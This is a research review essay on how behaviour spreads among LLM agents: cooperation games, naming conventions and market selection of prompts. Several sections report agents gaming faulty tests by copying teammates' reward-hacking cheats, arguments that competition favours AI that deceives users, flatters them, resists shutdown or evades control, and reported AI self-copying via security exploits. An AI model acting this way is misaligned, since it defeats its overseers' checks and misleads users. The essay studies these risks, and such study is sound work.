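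The benchmark also assumes exact copying. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, a language model rewrote each prompt it passed on, and agents' arithmetic accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in the condition without selection. That rise wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, but it shows why a starting share may be the wrong benchmark when a model rewrites what it copies. In that case, researchers have to measure what happens without selection.

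### Groups of four and groups of 64

Willis and colleagues' 2026 simulation of 512 users gave much worse results. Each user has an assistant running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and instructs it to act either selfishly or for the group. The assistants play 20 rounds in random groups, and after each round they learn only how many of the others cooperated. After each generation of games, users may copy a peer's model and instruction according to the Fermi rule, and a few switch at random.

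The researchers used three games. In the public goods game, contributions double before everyone shares them. In their version of the collective-risk game, each player can give up 1 unit per round, and everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group gives up theirs. In the common-pool game, players harvest a resource such as a forest, which recovers only if enough of them limit their harvest.

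The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% when a group earns the lowest total the game allows and 100% when it earns the highest.

| Game | Users with group-minded instructions, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

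In groups of 64, selfish instructions dominated and welfare collapsed in all three games. The 23% score in the collective-risk game is no better than the other two results, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would score about 24%. A group scores lowest when it misses the target by one contribution, because all its contributions are wasted.

Small groups can do well even when selection doesn't favour group-minded instructions. If payoffs made no difference, random switching would keep these instructions at 50% of users on average, and their share was higher than that only in the common-pool game. Small groups did well in that game largely because 84% of users ended up with Gemini, whose strategies preserved the resource in groups of four even when users had asked it to be selfish. When the researchers made selection four times stronger, 87% of users had a Gemini assistant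 instructed to be selfish, yet welfare rose to 94%.

The label "aggressive" can mislead in the same way. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, aggressive ones took over in 23% of runs from an equal start, up from 2%. But the rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.43 per round against each other, compared with 1.00 for the originals, so a population of them would lose much less than one of the originals. How often a label wins is therefore a poor guide to what the final population earns.

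### Why the two studies disagree

GPT-5.4 Mini produced opposite results in the two kinds of simulation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the plain prompt, its aggressive strategies took over in 2% of runs from an equal start. In groups of 64, its selfish strategies ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. Since both results come from the same model, a difference between older and newer models can't explain the contrast.

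Reciprocity is a better explanation. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned only 1.08 per round against its cooperative ones, which earned 1.07. The cooperative strategies responded to defection by defecting too, so the aggressive ones could not exploit them for long, and both earned nearly two points less per round than they would have from mutual cooperation.

In the group games, a player can respond only to the number of cooperators. The most typical of Claude's group-minded strategies for the public goods game contributes whenever at least half of the others did so in the last round. In a group of four, one defection reduces the share of cooperators each other player sees by a third, which may be enough to change their behaviour. In a group of 64, it reduces that share by less than two percentage points, so a free-rider usually goes unpunished. If free-riding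 spreads, cooperators can respond only by withdrawing their own contributions, which also hurts other cooperators.

Larger groups also weaken the incentive to contribute to the public good. For each unit contributed, a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64. The simulation therefore can't separate the effect of weaker reciprocity from that of a lower personal return. Multiplying contributions by 32 in groups of 64 would keep the return at one half and allow a fairer comparison.

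Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because of group selection, but their own check gives this explanation little support. If half of all users give group-minded instructions, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of such users, and its members may earn enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 would almost never consist entirely of them. Lucky groupings should have mattered less when each user played 16 games before anyone copied, instead of four, but welfare in groups of four hardly changed, at 63%, 57% and 90%.

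Zúñiga Bolívar proposes that the copying rule or the population size might explain the disagreement. Neither can explain the contrast between groups of four and 64, because the simulations for both group sizes used the Fermi rule and 512 users, but they may contribute to the difference between the two studies. Running the two-player dilemma with the Fermi rule and 512 users would test this directly.

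*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) provides further evidence for reciprocity. It tests the same model, Gemma-3-12B, in a two-player and a four-player game. Agents had a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona and could exchange messages. In the two-player game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the deceptive agents died out when the measured payoffs were put into the replicator equation. In the four-player game, agents either harvested apples or cleaned up the pollution that stopped apples from growing. A single deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.1 per round, and the others earned 1.4 each.

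Deceptive agents promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. Without messages, the deceptive agent's lead was smaller, at 3.8 against 2.1. Agents that copied the highest earner in their group would therefore copy the deceiver. Tirapongprasert and colleagues explain that a player in the two-player game can stop cooperating with a partner that lies, but clean surroundings benefit liars as much as everyone else. CoopEval's results fit this pattern, since repetition recovered 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma but only 33% in a three-player public goods game.

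### What a selection strength of 1 means

Willis and colleagues and Huynh and colleagues both use the Fermi rule with a selection strength of 1, but the number means something different in each study. The former rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1. The latter use raw payoffs, which run from 0 to 40. The table shows how likely an agent in Huynh and colleagues' game would be to copy a higher earner under each convention:

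| Payoff gap | Payoffs rescaled to 0–1 | Raw payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 50.6% | 73% |
| 10 units | 56% | 99.995% |
| 40 units (the maximum) | 73% | almost 100% |

Raw payoffs span 40 units, while rescaled payoffs span one, so the same stated selection strength is in effect 40 times greater with raw payoffs. A one-unit gap in raw payoffs has as much influence as the largest possible gap in rescaled payoffs.

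Most gaps are also well below the maximum. In the 2026 study's public goods game with groups of 64, a player who never contributes earns 0.34 more on the rescaled payoffs than a groupmate who always does. The contributor would copy the free-rider 58% of the time, and the free-rider would copy the contributor 42% of the time. This mild bias still almost eliminated contributions, because it operated for 2,000 generations in a population large enough that chance mattered little.

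The main conclusion about group size holds under moderate changes in selection strength. With selection four times weaker, welfare in the three games was 67% to 83% in groups of four and 19% to 26% in groups of 64. With selection four times stronger, it was 49% to 94% in groups of four and 1% to 24% in groups of 64. But these tests cover a 16-fold range, less than the 40-fold difference between the two payoff conventions. In Huynh and colleagues' simulation, the same models won under stronger selection but not under weak selection.

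*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* points out that selection strength and payoff scale affect the simulated copying only through their product. A study that reports just one of them therefore hasn't specified how strongly agents prefer to copy higher earners. Changing the scale after the games affects only the simulated copying, but changing it in the prompts can also alter how the language models play, and therefore the payoffs that go into the simulation.

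The Moran process used for the prisoner's dilemma has a different weakness. It copies agents in proportion to their payoffs, so its predictions stay the same if every payoff is multiplied by ten but change if a constant is added. For GPT-4o with the plain prompt and an equal start, cooperative agents earn 19% more than aggressive ones. Adding 10 points to every payoff would leave the players' incentives the same but shrink this advantage to 3%, and chance would decide many more of the runs.

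Researchers can't determine which scale is right by measuring payoffs more accurately. To make a forecast about AI assistants, they would need to know how much more likely people are to switch to another assistant when it earns its user an extra dollar.

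## Does behaviour spread between AI agents because it pays?

Experiments with language model agents only partly support the assumption that agents copy those who earn more. Agents copied a teammate's cheating most readily when it had succeeded, but many also copied it after it had failed. In a naming game, agents adopted one another's words even though neither partner ever earned more than the other.

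### Cheating in teams of programming agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and analysis in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for checking its code. One test required a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code aimed at particular tests and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer that test required.

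Only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled the code "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

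This contrast may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because teams that already had a cheater may have been working on problems where agents are more likely to cheat. A third of team agents cheated even in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record who did not receive it, 4 of 68 cheated.

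Other experiments allow a cleaner comparison because Vaid chose what each agent saw in the record:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

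### Cheats that didn't pay

If agents copy each other based only on payoff, a cheat that the test rejects should not spread. Honest solutions also failed the faulty test, so their payoff was no higher than a rejected cheat's, and the exact prediction depends on how agents treat equal payoffs. Under Schlag's rule, an agent never copies another with the same payoff. Under the Fermi rule, it copies half the time, but cheaters copy honest agents as often as honest agents copy cheaters, so cheating has no tendency to increase.

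The clearest evidence against this prediction comes from a record with an added line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In this version, the cheater had done worse than its honest teammates, yet 68% of agents cheated, compared with 96% without the line. Some of the 68% would probably have cheated anyway, given the 44% in the table.

In another experiment, the record had no labels, and one of six teammates had cheated. Of the 80 agents that saw the record, 61 (76%) cheated. If each agent had picked one teammate at random to imitate, only about 17% would be expected to cheat, even if they always copied the teammate they picked.

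Vaid also had an AI reviewer read each submission. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. This rate is harder to interpret, because about the same share of agents cheated in the first team experiment before seeing any teammate's work.

The odds of copying a cheat were 22 times higher when the record labelled it accepted than when the record showed a rejection, a reversed acceptance or no label. Agents could also run the visible tests themselves, so after seeing a rejected cheat, they could check that the same trick made the faulty test pass. The results therefore count against the idea that agents copy according to what others earned, but are compatible with agents working out for themselves what would pass.

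### Permission, method or conformity

One explanation is that agents take an accepted cheat as a sign that the rule against cheating doesn't really apply. The effect of the sentence about acceptance supports this, as do the agents' written explanations, which often gave the acceptance as their reason for cheating.

Warnings also reduced cheating, without changing what the cheat earned or the code on display. Each warning was a message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and repeated the rule. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record had no labels, one warning cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Warnings were much less effective when the record labelled the cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled.

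Another explanation is that the record shows agents how to pass the tests. No honest solution could pass them, but a teammate's cheat could. This would explain why many agents copied rejected cheats. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the source of the code also mattered. All 84 agents cheated when the record presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's work, compared with 72 of 84 when it presented the same code as their own earlier attempt.

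Conformity, in the sense of following the majority, fits these results less well, because an agent that followed the majority would have copied the five honest teammates rather than the one cheater. Seeing honest work fail could even encourage cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates whose code had failed, 14% cheated despite having no cheater to copy, compared with none when the record was empty.

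Cheating carried over to new problems, but mostly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. An evolutionary model requires behaviour to pass from one agent to its successors, but little of the cheating passed to the new agents here.

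### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

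Much of the early cheating can't have come from the planted cheater. Its six neighbours made up at most 3% of the 191 agents that were free to choose, but 11% of agents cheated in the first round. A likely cause is that agents saw honest neighbours fail. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Neighbours in the same network share a problem and may share warnings, so those conditions, as well as copying, may help explain the gap between 44% and 2%.

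### How agents agree on a name

Cheating can earn an agent more than honest work, but no name is better than another in the naming game that language models play in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). Two agents, drawn at random from a population of 24 copies of one model, each choose a name from a list of ten letters. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent sees its last five encounters, but its instructions don't mention a larger population.

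With three of the four models tested, the whole population agreed on one letter by the 15th round. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The agents couldn't have been copying partners that earned more, because both partners always earned the same. They responded to their own results. In a version with two names, a Llama 3.1 agent followed a form of win-stay, lose-shift, keeping its name after 99.4% of matches and switching to its partner's name after 97.3% of mismatches.

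The replicator equation also predicts agreement in this game, since agents using the more common name match more often and earn more. So we can't tell from agreement alone why a behaviour spreads. The two accounts make different predictions about which name wins and how easily another can replace it.

The payoffs are the same for every name, so the replicator equation gives no name an advantage at the start. In the experiments, some letters won much more often than others, even with models whose first choices showed no significant preference. A test with the letters Q and M shows how this can happen. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, which is not significantly different from half, but 56.3% of the time by their third. The increase came largely from agents that had failed to match twice. Those that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while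 those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. M's advantage grew in later encounters, because agents met M more often and so matched on it more often.

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias arising from individually unbiased agents, where "unbiased" describes only an agent's first choice. Each agent treats the two letters differently only after a mixed history, so a developer who tests one agent with an empty memory would miss the bias.

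The researchers then introduced committed agents that always used the other name. If a share c of the population uses the new name, its users earn 100c − 50(1 − c) on average and users of the old name earn 100(1 − c) − 50c. The replicator equation therefore predicts that the new name spreads only when c is above one half, whichever name it is. The measured thresholds ranged from 2% to 67%. With Llama 3, one committed agent in a population of 48 could be enough, whereas Llama 2 could require 16 out of 24. Names that tended to win from a fresh start were harder to overturn, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%.

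Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may simply recognise the game and reproduce an outcome from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) report that every model they asked answered that it was playing a single partner. They add that a memorised outcome wouldn't explain why committed agents can overturn an established name. They accept that a model may have learned in training to repeat whatever worked. That would explain where the agents' rule for choosing names came from, but the rule still doesn't involve comparing earnings.

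### When researchers build in the copying

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, as in the imitation simulations described earlier, software does the copying. When an agent goes bankrupt, the software replaces it with a new agent whose prompt is an altered copy of a profitable agent's prompt. The agents never learn what anyone earned.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) compares agents that copy others by a built-in rule with agents that decide for themselves. The agents share a fishery, and each chooses how much effort to put into fishing. Each eats a fixed amount every round and starves if it runs out. Agents can also give up some of their own resources to punish others, and can vote on a common norm, such as a limit on catches. Simple rule-based agents copy the effort levels and beliefs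 of others by the Fermi rule. Language model agents read about how their peers have fared and draw their own conclusions.

Where fish grew back quickly, rule-based populations that mixed altruistic and selfish agents did best, because agents had more varied behaviour to copy. Mixed populations of language models had no consistent advantage. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the absence of explicit copying, which left the agents closer to their starting norms.

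The researchers also tested three language models with voting, information about peers, or both removed, and counted the rounds until the fish ran out or an agent starved, up to a maximum of 50. Populations lasted 16.2 rounds on average with neither, 17.6 with only the information, and 27.1 with only voting. The average over all versions was 21.0, which implies about 23 for the version with both. Learning about successful peers therefore helped little by itself and seems to have made voting less effective.

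The proposed reason is that agents imitate short-term winners, which in a fishery are often the agents that overfish. Information about peers did help in some populations that started out altruistic. Survival times alone don't show how often agents copied a higher earner, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

Where copying is built in, its effect on cooperation also depends on whether the software selects single prompts or whole groups of them. In a public goods game with groups of four, where contributions double, a lone free-rider ends with 2.5 units and each contributor with 1.5. A developer who copies the highest-earning individual prompt therefore spreads free-riding, as happened in Huynh and colleagues' single group of six. Copying all four prompts from the highest-earning group, which biologists call group selection, instead spreads contributing, because a group with k contributors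 earns 4 + k units in total.

Selecting whole groups works only if the groups differ and their members are copied together. If the developer also copies successful prompts within each group, free-riding can spread before the groups are compared. The measure of a group's success also matters. *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* argues that selecting whole groups could counter selfish behaviour in AI, and its title describes one such measure. If a group's score is its lowest earner's payoff, the score in this example is 2 units when all four members contribute and 1.5 when three do, so it rises when the last member starts contributing. But it falls from 1 to 0.5 when the first member of a group of free-riders starts contributing, which would make cooperation harder to start.

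### Telling contagion from payoff-biased copying

In a simple model of contagion, an agent adopts a behaviour with some probability each time it sees it. In a model of conformity, the agent tends to adopt whatever most others do. These models and payoff-biased copying make different predictions about cheating:

| Situation | Contagion | Conformity | Payoff-biased copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent in six cheats | Cheating spreads | Cheating declines | Depends on what the cheater earns |
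| Cheats earn less than honest work | Cheating still spreads | Spreads only if most agents cheat | Cheating declines |
| More agents cheat, with the same earnings | Each adds another chance to catch it | Sharp rise near a majority | More chances to copy a cheater, if cheating pays |

Vaid's results fit contagion better than the other two, but not exactly. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%. If each further cheat had the same independent effect, three would raise it to 89%, but the measured rate was 68%. Seeing the same cheat again apparently added little, which would make sense if the first had already conveyed permission or a method. The shortfall could also mean that agents rarely cheat on certain problems, whatever they see.

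A better test would vary success and exposure separately. Honest work could never pass the visible tests in these experiments, so agents had no successful honest example to copy. Researchers could use tasks where both an honest solution and a forbidden shortcut pass, but the honest one scores higher. If agents that see both still take up the shortcut, exposure is causing it to spread. Researchers could also place agents that already cheat among honest agents that score higher. Under payoff-biased copying, the cheaters should switch back to honest work, whereas simple contagion gives no reason to expect this.

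Outside the laboratory, similar behaviour among neighbouring agents does not show that the behaviour spread between them, because copies of one model can react to the same faulty test in the same way without any contact. To establish that it spread because it pays, investigators would need a log of what each agent had seen before it acted, including any information about earnings.

How a developer should respond to a cheat depends on why it spreads. If agents copy only behaviour that is rewarded, rejecting the cheat should stop it from spreading. If they copy it just because they see it, the developer also has to remove it from the shared record, which Vaid proposes for future experiments.

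## Does market competition make AI systems evolve by natural selection?

In most of the simulations described so far, the researchers programmed the rule for copying successful agents. Evolutionary models apply outside the laboratory only if something in the market also causes AI systems that do well to leave more successors like themselves. Some researchers expect competition to do this and to favour selfish AI. Others reply that people decide which AI systems to build and keep, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed.

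### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970, Richard Lewontin, who had earlier applied game theory to evolution, set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, use them as a starting point:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Differential reproduction: members with different characteristics survive and reproduce at different rates.
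- Heredity: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too.

AI systems clearly vary. Companies train different models, other developers adapt them, and users give them different prompts.

Heredity is strongest when systems are copied directly. A copied prompt, or a model adapted with some extra training, starts out with nearly everything its parent had. A model trained from scratch inherits no weights, but Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it counts as a descendant because developers reuse successful designs, data and training environments. On this view, later versions only have to resemble earlier ones. Lewontin's 1970 wording is stricter because it requires more successful parents to tend to have more successful offspring. Resemblance doesn't guarantee this, since a new model could share its predecessor's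 design and still attract far fewer users.

Developers also borrow ideas from rivals, so traits spread between lineages as well as from parent to child. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection has less influence when lineages mix in this way. Models on Hugging Face fit their description, since two models adapted from the same parent were more alike than a parent and its child.

Differential reproduction is harder to check because an AI model can reproduce in several ways. A popular model runs as more copies, other developers may adapt it, and its own company may build the next version from it. One can happen without the others. A model with millions of users leaves no direct descendants if the company trains its replacement from scratch, and the company can withdraw even a popular model for everyone at once. Prompts are closer to the biological case because users keep and copy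 those that work and abandon the rest.

The market therefore seems to meet Lewontin's conditions, at least loosely, but those conditions don't determine which characteristics will spread. Dog breeding meets them too, and so would a contest in which only the most aggressive dogs survived.

### Why competition might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks counts behaviour as selfish if it helps an AI's own information spread at the expense of others, whatever the AI's aims. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, although it knows nothing about genes. In its strongest form, his argument doesn't depend on developers wanting selfish AI or on an AI intending to be selfish.

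Suppose one company instructs its AI agent never to break the law, and a competitor instructs its agent only not to get caught. The competitor's agent can do everything the first one can, plus things that are illegal, so it will sometimes earn more. Other companies copy whatever is profitable. A few responsible developers can't prevent this alone, because less careful rivals will outgrow them.

Being hard to switch off helps an AI spread too. A company is more likely to keep an AI that its daily operations depend on than one it could easily do without, even if nobody planned the dependence. An AI can also spread by appearing more useful than it is, for example by telling users what they want to hear. Once AI systems design their own successors, many generations could pass in a short time, and people could have less and less influence over each one.

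This argument depends on how much faster companies with less constrained agents grow, as the replicator equation shows. If they grow faster by 2 percentage points a month, they would go from 1% of the market to half of it in about 19 years. With a difference of 10 percentage points, it would take just under four years. The advantage could also be negative. If an offence brings in $1 million and the authorities catch 10% of offences, breaking the law is profitable on average only when the penalty is below $10 million. With a higher penalty, selection favours the agent that obeys the law. Hendrycks allows for this, since his less constrained agent risks getting caught "if the fines do not exceed the profits".

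Hendrycks also points out that engineers could inspect the explicit rules of IBM's 1997 chess program Deep Blue but can't fully explain the neural networks that replaced such programs. This suggests that developers will give up transparency for better performance. It is weaker evidence that competition favours selfishness, because a system can be hard to understand without spreading at anyone's expense.

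### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that the argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. The minimal sense includes breeding, but selection reliably produces selfish creatures only when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses the survivors. Dog breeders, for example, have produced meek and obedient animals by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it matters little to biological theory, but Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve.

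Their test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models and made slightly altered copies of itself. Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could select for lethal weapons just as some breeders select for vicious dogs. But selection by people doesn't generally favor selfishness, and developers will probably try to remove it.

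One objection is that markets can produce outcomes nobody chose. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition, because customers, regulators and courts penalised accidents. They acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and engineers don't understand its inner workings. Customers may also never find out that an AI gave them bad advice, whereas a plane crash is public.

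An AI that understood how people were selecting it could also hide traits they disliked. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would only hide selfish motives if it already had them, so deception can't explain how the selfishness evolved. This is a good answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but it doesn't show that selection would remove selfishness from another source, such as training on human writing.

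Both sides of the dispute predict that AI will be sycophantic, so evidence of sycophancy doesn't settle it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic, not domineering, and that the danger lies in chatbots that confirm people's unrealistic beliefs. Hendrycks also expects sycophancy, but counts it among the traits that can help an AI spread even when they harm its users.

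### The 2026 exchange about evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. This closely matches the distinction between domestication and going feral, but they find breeding AI much less reassuring than domestication.

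The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that people should keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. The main reason it gives is that animal breeders selected for traits that don't affect human control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. It predicts that greater ability will make AI better at deceiving people and escaping control. It also warns that imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

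In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes two further objections from the paper. The first is that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so many users and competitors influence which versions succeed. The second is that selection happens at several stages. A company may select a model for docility, and a platform that uses it may then select for engagement or for the ability to get past filters.

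Boudry replies that many breeders with different aims are still breeders. Most crops and dog breeds arose this way, and varied aims make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. Chess programs have become far stronger than people without becoming harder to control, but they only choose moves on a board, so they are a poor guide to agents that can run code on other computers. Models that deceive people also do badly because developers retrain them, but retraining works only against deception that developers detect.

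The two sides also disagree about how closely current methods resemble an ecosystem. In Tierra, an older simulation, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among them, so blind selection can produce selfish software. Müller and colleagues argue that newer systems are moving in this direction, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which programming agents rewrite their own code. Boudry points out that those agents reproduce largely according to their scores on coding tests that people chose.

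In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to test for. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They think this copying could make uncontrolled evolution possible, though they don't regard it as a product of evolution. Copying alone would not be enough, because selection also needs variation, which is why Boudry and Friederich classify most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection.

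Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders judged animals by visible traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. If a developer ignores how users react, a deployed language model has nothing to gain from deception, since its future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone. But if the developer trains the next version on answers that users liked, misleading answers that pleased them can influence that version.

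The practical disagreement between Boudry and Müller and colleagues is fairly narrow. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, but expects a long contest like the one with computer viruses, while Müller and colleagues think human society could collapse. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable criteria for deciding when an AI deployment is evolvable enough to require controls.

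In the title of their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao question the focus on selfishness. An October 2026 experiment shows how selection can produce harmful results without any agent pursuing its own interests.

### Twenty agents in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues created populations of 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their prompts, which began as rewritten versions of one short instruction to answer arithmetic questions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

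Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged 1 unit for each token an agent wrote. An agent with a negative balance went bankrupt, and software replaced it with a new one. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by revising the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The researchers told neither the agents nor Claude how the payments worked, so none of them could plan around the rules.

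At first, the two markets were about equally harsh. In the market where errors were costly, an agent with the average accuracy of 37% would lose 215 units per round. In the market where tokens were costly, an agent that wrote the average 309 tokens would lose 209 units per round. Both would go bankrupt in about five rounds. To break even, an agent had to get 80% of answers right in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens in the second.

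The researchers ran each market ten times, along with ten runs that had no selection. The averages were:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round | Original prompts (of 20) with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 | 6.7 |

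Fines led to prompts that told agents to work step by step and check their calculations, while token charges led to prompts such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs with token charges, a single lineage reached fixation, meaning that every agent in the final population descended from the same original prompt.

Right and wrong answers earned the same in the token market, so agents had no reason to be inaccurate. Accuracy still fell, because the model solves such problems by writing out the steps, and prompts that made it write less also made it work through fewer steps. Biologists call characteristics like token use and accuracy correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other. The correlation between the two was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the runs without selection, so it came from the model rather than the market.

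Correlated traits make the comparison with breeding less reassuring. Breeders can get traits they never selected for, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. Even if no customer wants selfish AI, selfishness could spread if it tends to come with something customers pay for. The market experiment doesn't test this, but the paper reporting it cites two cases in which training had a similar side effect. Training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated ways, and training models for human approval made them more sycophantic and less accurate.

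### Telling selection from biased rewriting

The runs without selection (the "neutral condition") had no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, software removed two agents at random and replaced them with new agents, whose prompts were rewritten from those of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%.

The rise may have been chance, since it wasn't statistically significant after correction for 12 comparisons (p = 0.117, or 0.039 uncorrected). It could also reflect mutation bias, a tendency for new variants to differ from their parents in a particular direction. Claude may tend to add instructions about care and clarity when it rewrites a prompt, which would make agents more accurate whether or not accuracy was rewarded.

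The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as a general description of evolution, separates the two effects:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is a parent's trait, w is its number of offspring, w̄ is the average number of offspring, and Δz is its offspring's average trait minus its own. The first term measures selection and is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term measures changes that happen in copying. The replicator equation has no second term because it assumes that offspring are exact copies.

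Suppose half the agents in a population are 80% accurate and half are 20% accurate, for an average of 50%. If the more accurate agents leave 1.2 offspring each and the others 0.8, selection raises the average by 6 percentage points. If rewriting also makes each offspring 5 points more accurate than its parent, the average rises to 61%. An observer who saw only the totals might credit selection with all 11 points, although the average would rise by 5 without it.

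The market experiment shows how easily the change from the first round to the last could be mistaken for the effect of selection. Where agents paid for errors, token use rose in all ten runs, from 312 to 443 on average. But it also reached 383 in the neutral condition, which had no selection, and the difference between the two final figures wasn't significant. Accuracy rose 57 points, from 37% to 94%, but ended only 27 points above the neutral condition. Where agents paid for tokens, the change over time understated the effect of selection. Accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral condition, about twice its fall from the first round to the last.

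These subtractions are rough. In the market with fines, an average of 0.74 agents per round went bankrupt and were replaced, compared with two replacements per round in the neutral condition, so there were fewer rewrites in which a bias could build up. The fines may therefore have raised accuracy by more than 27 points.

Vallinder and Hughes's donor game had no neutral condition, and they acknowledge that their design can't rule out mutation bias as the cause of the changes they saw. Repeating the game with randomly chosen survivors would help separate mutation bias from selection.

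### What if customers check the answers?

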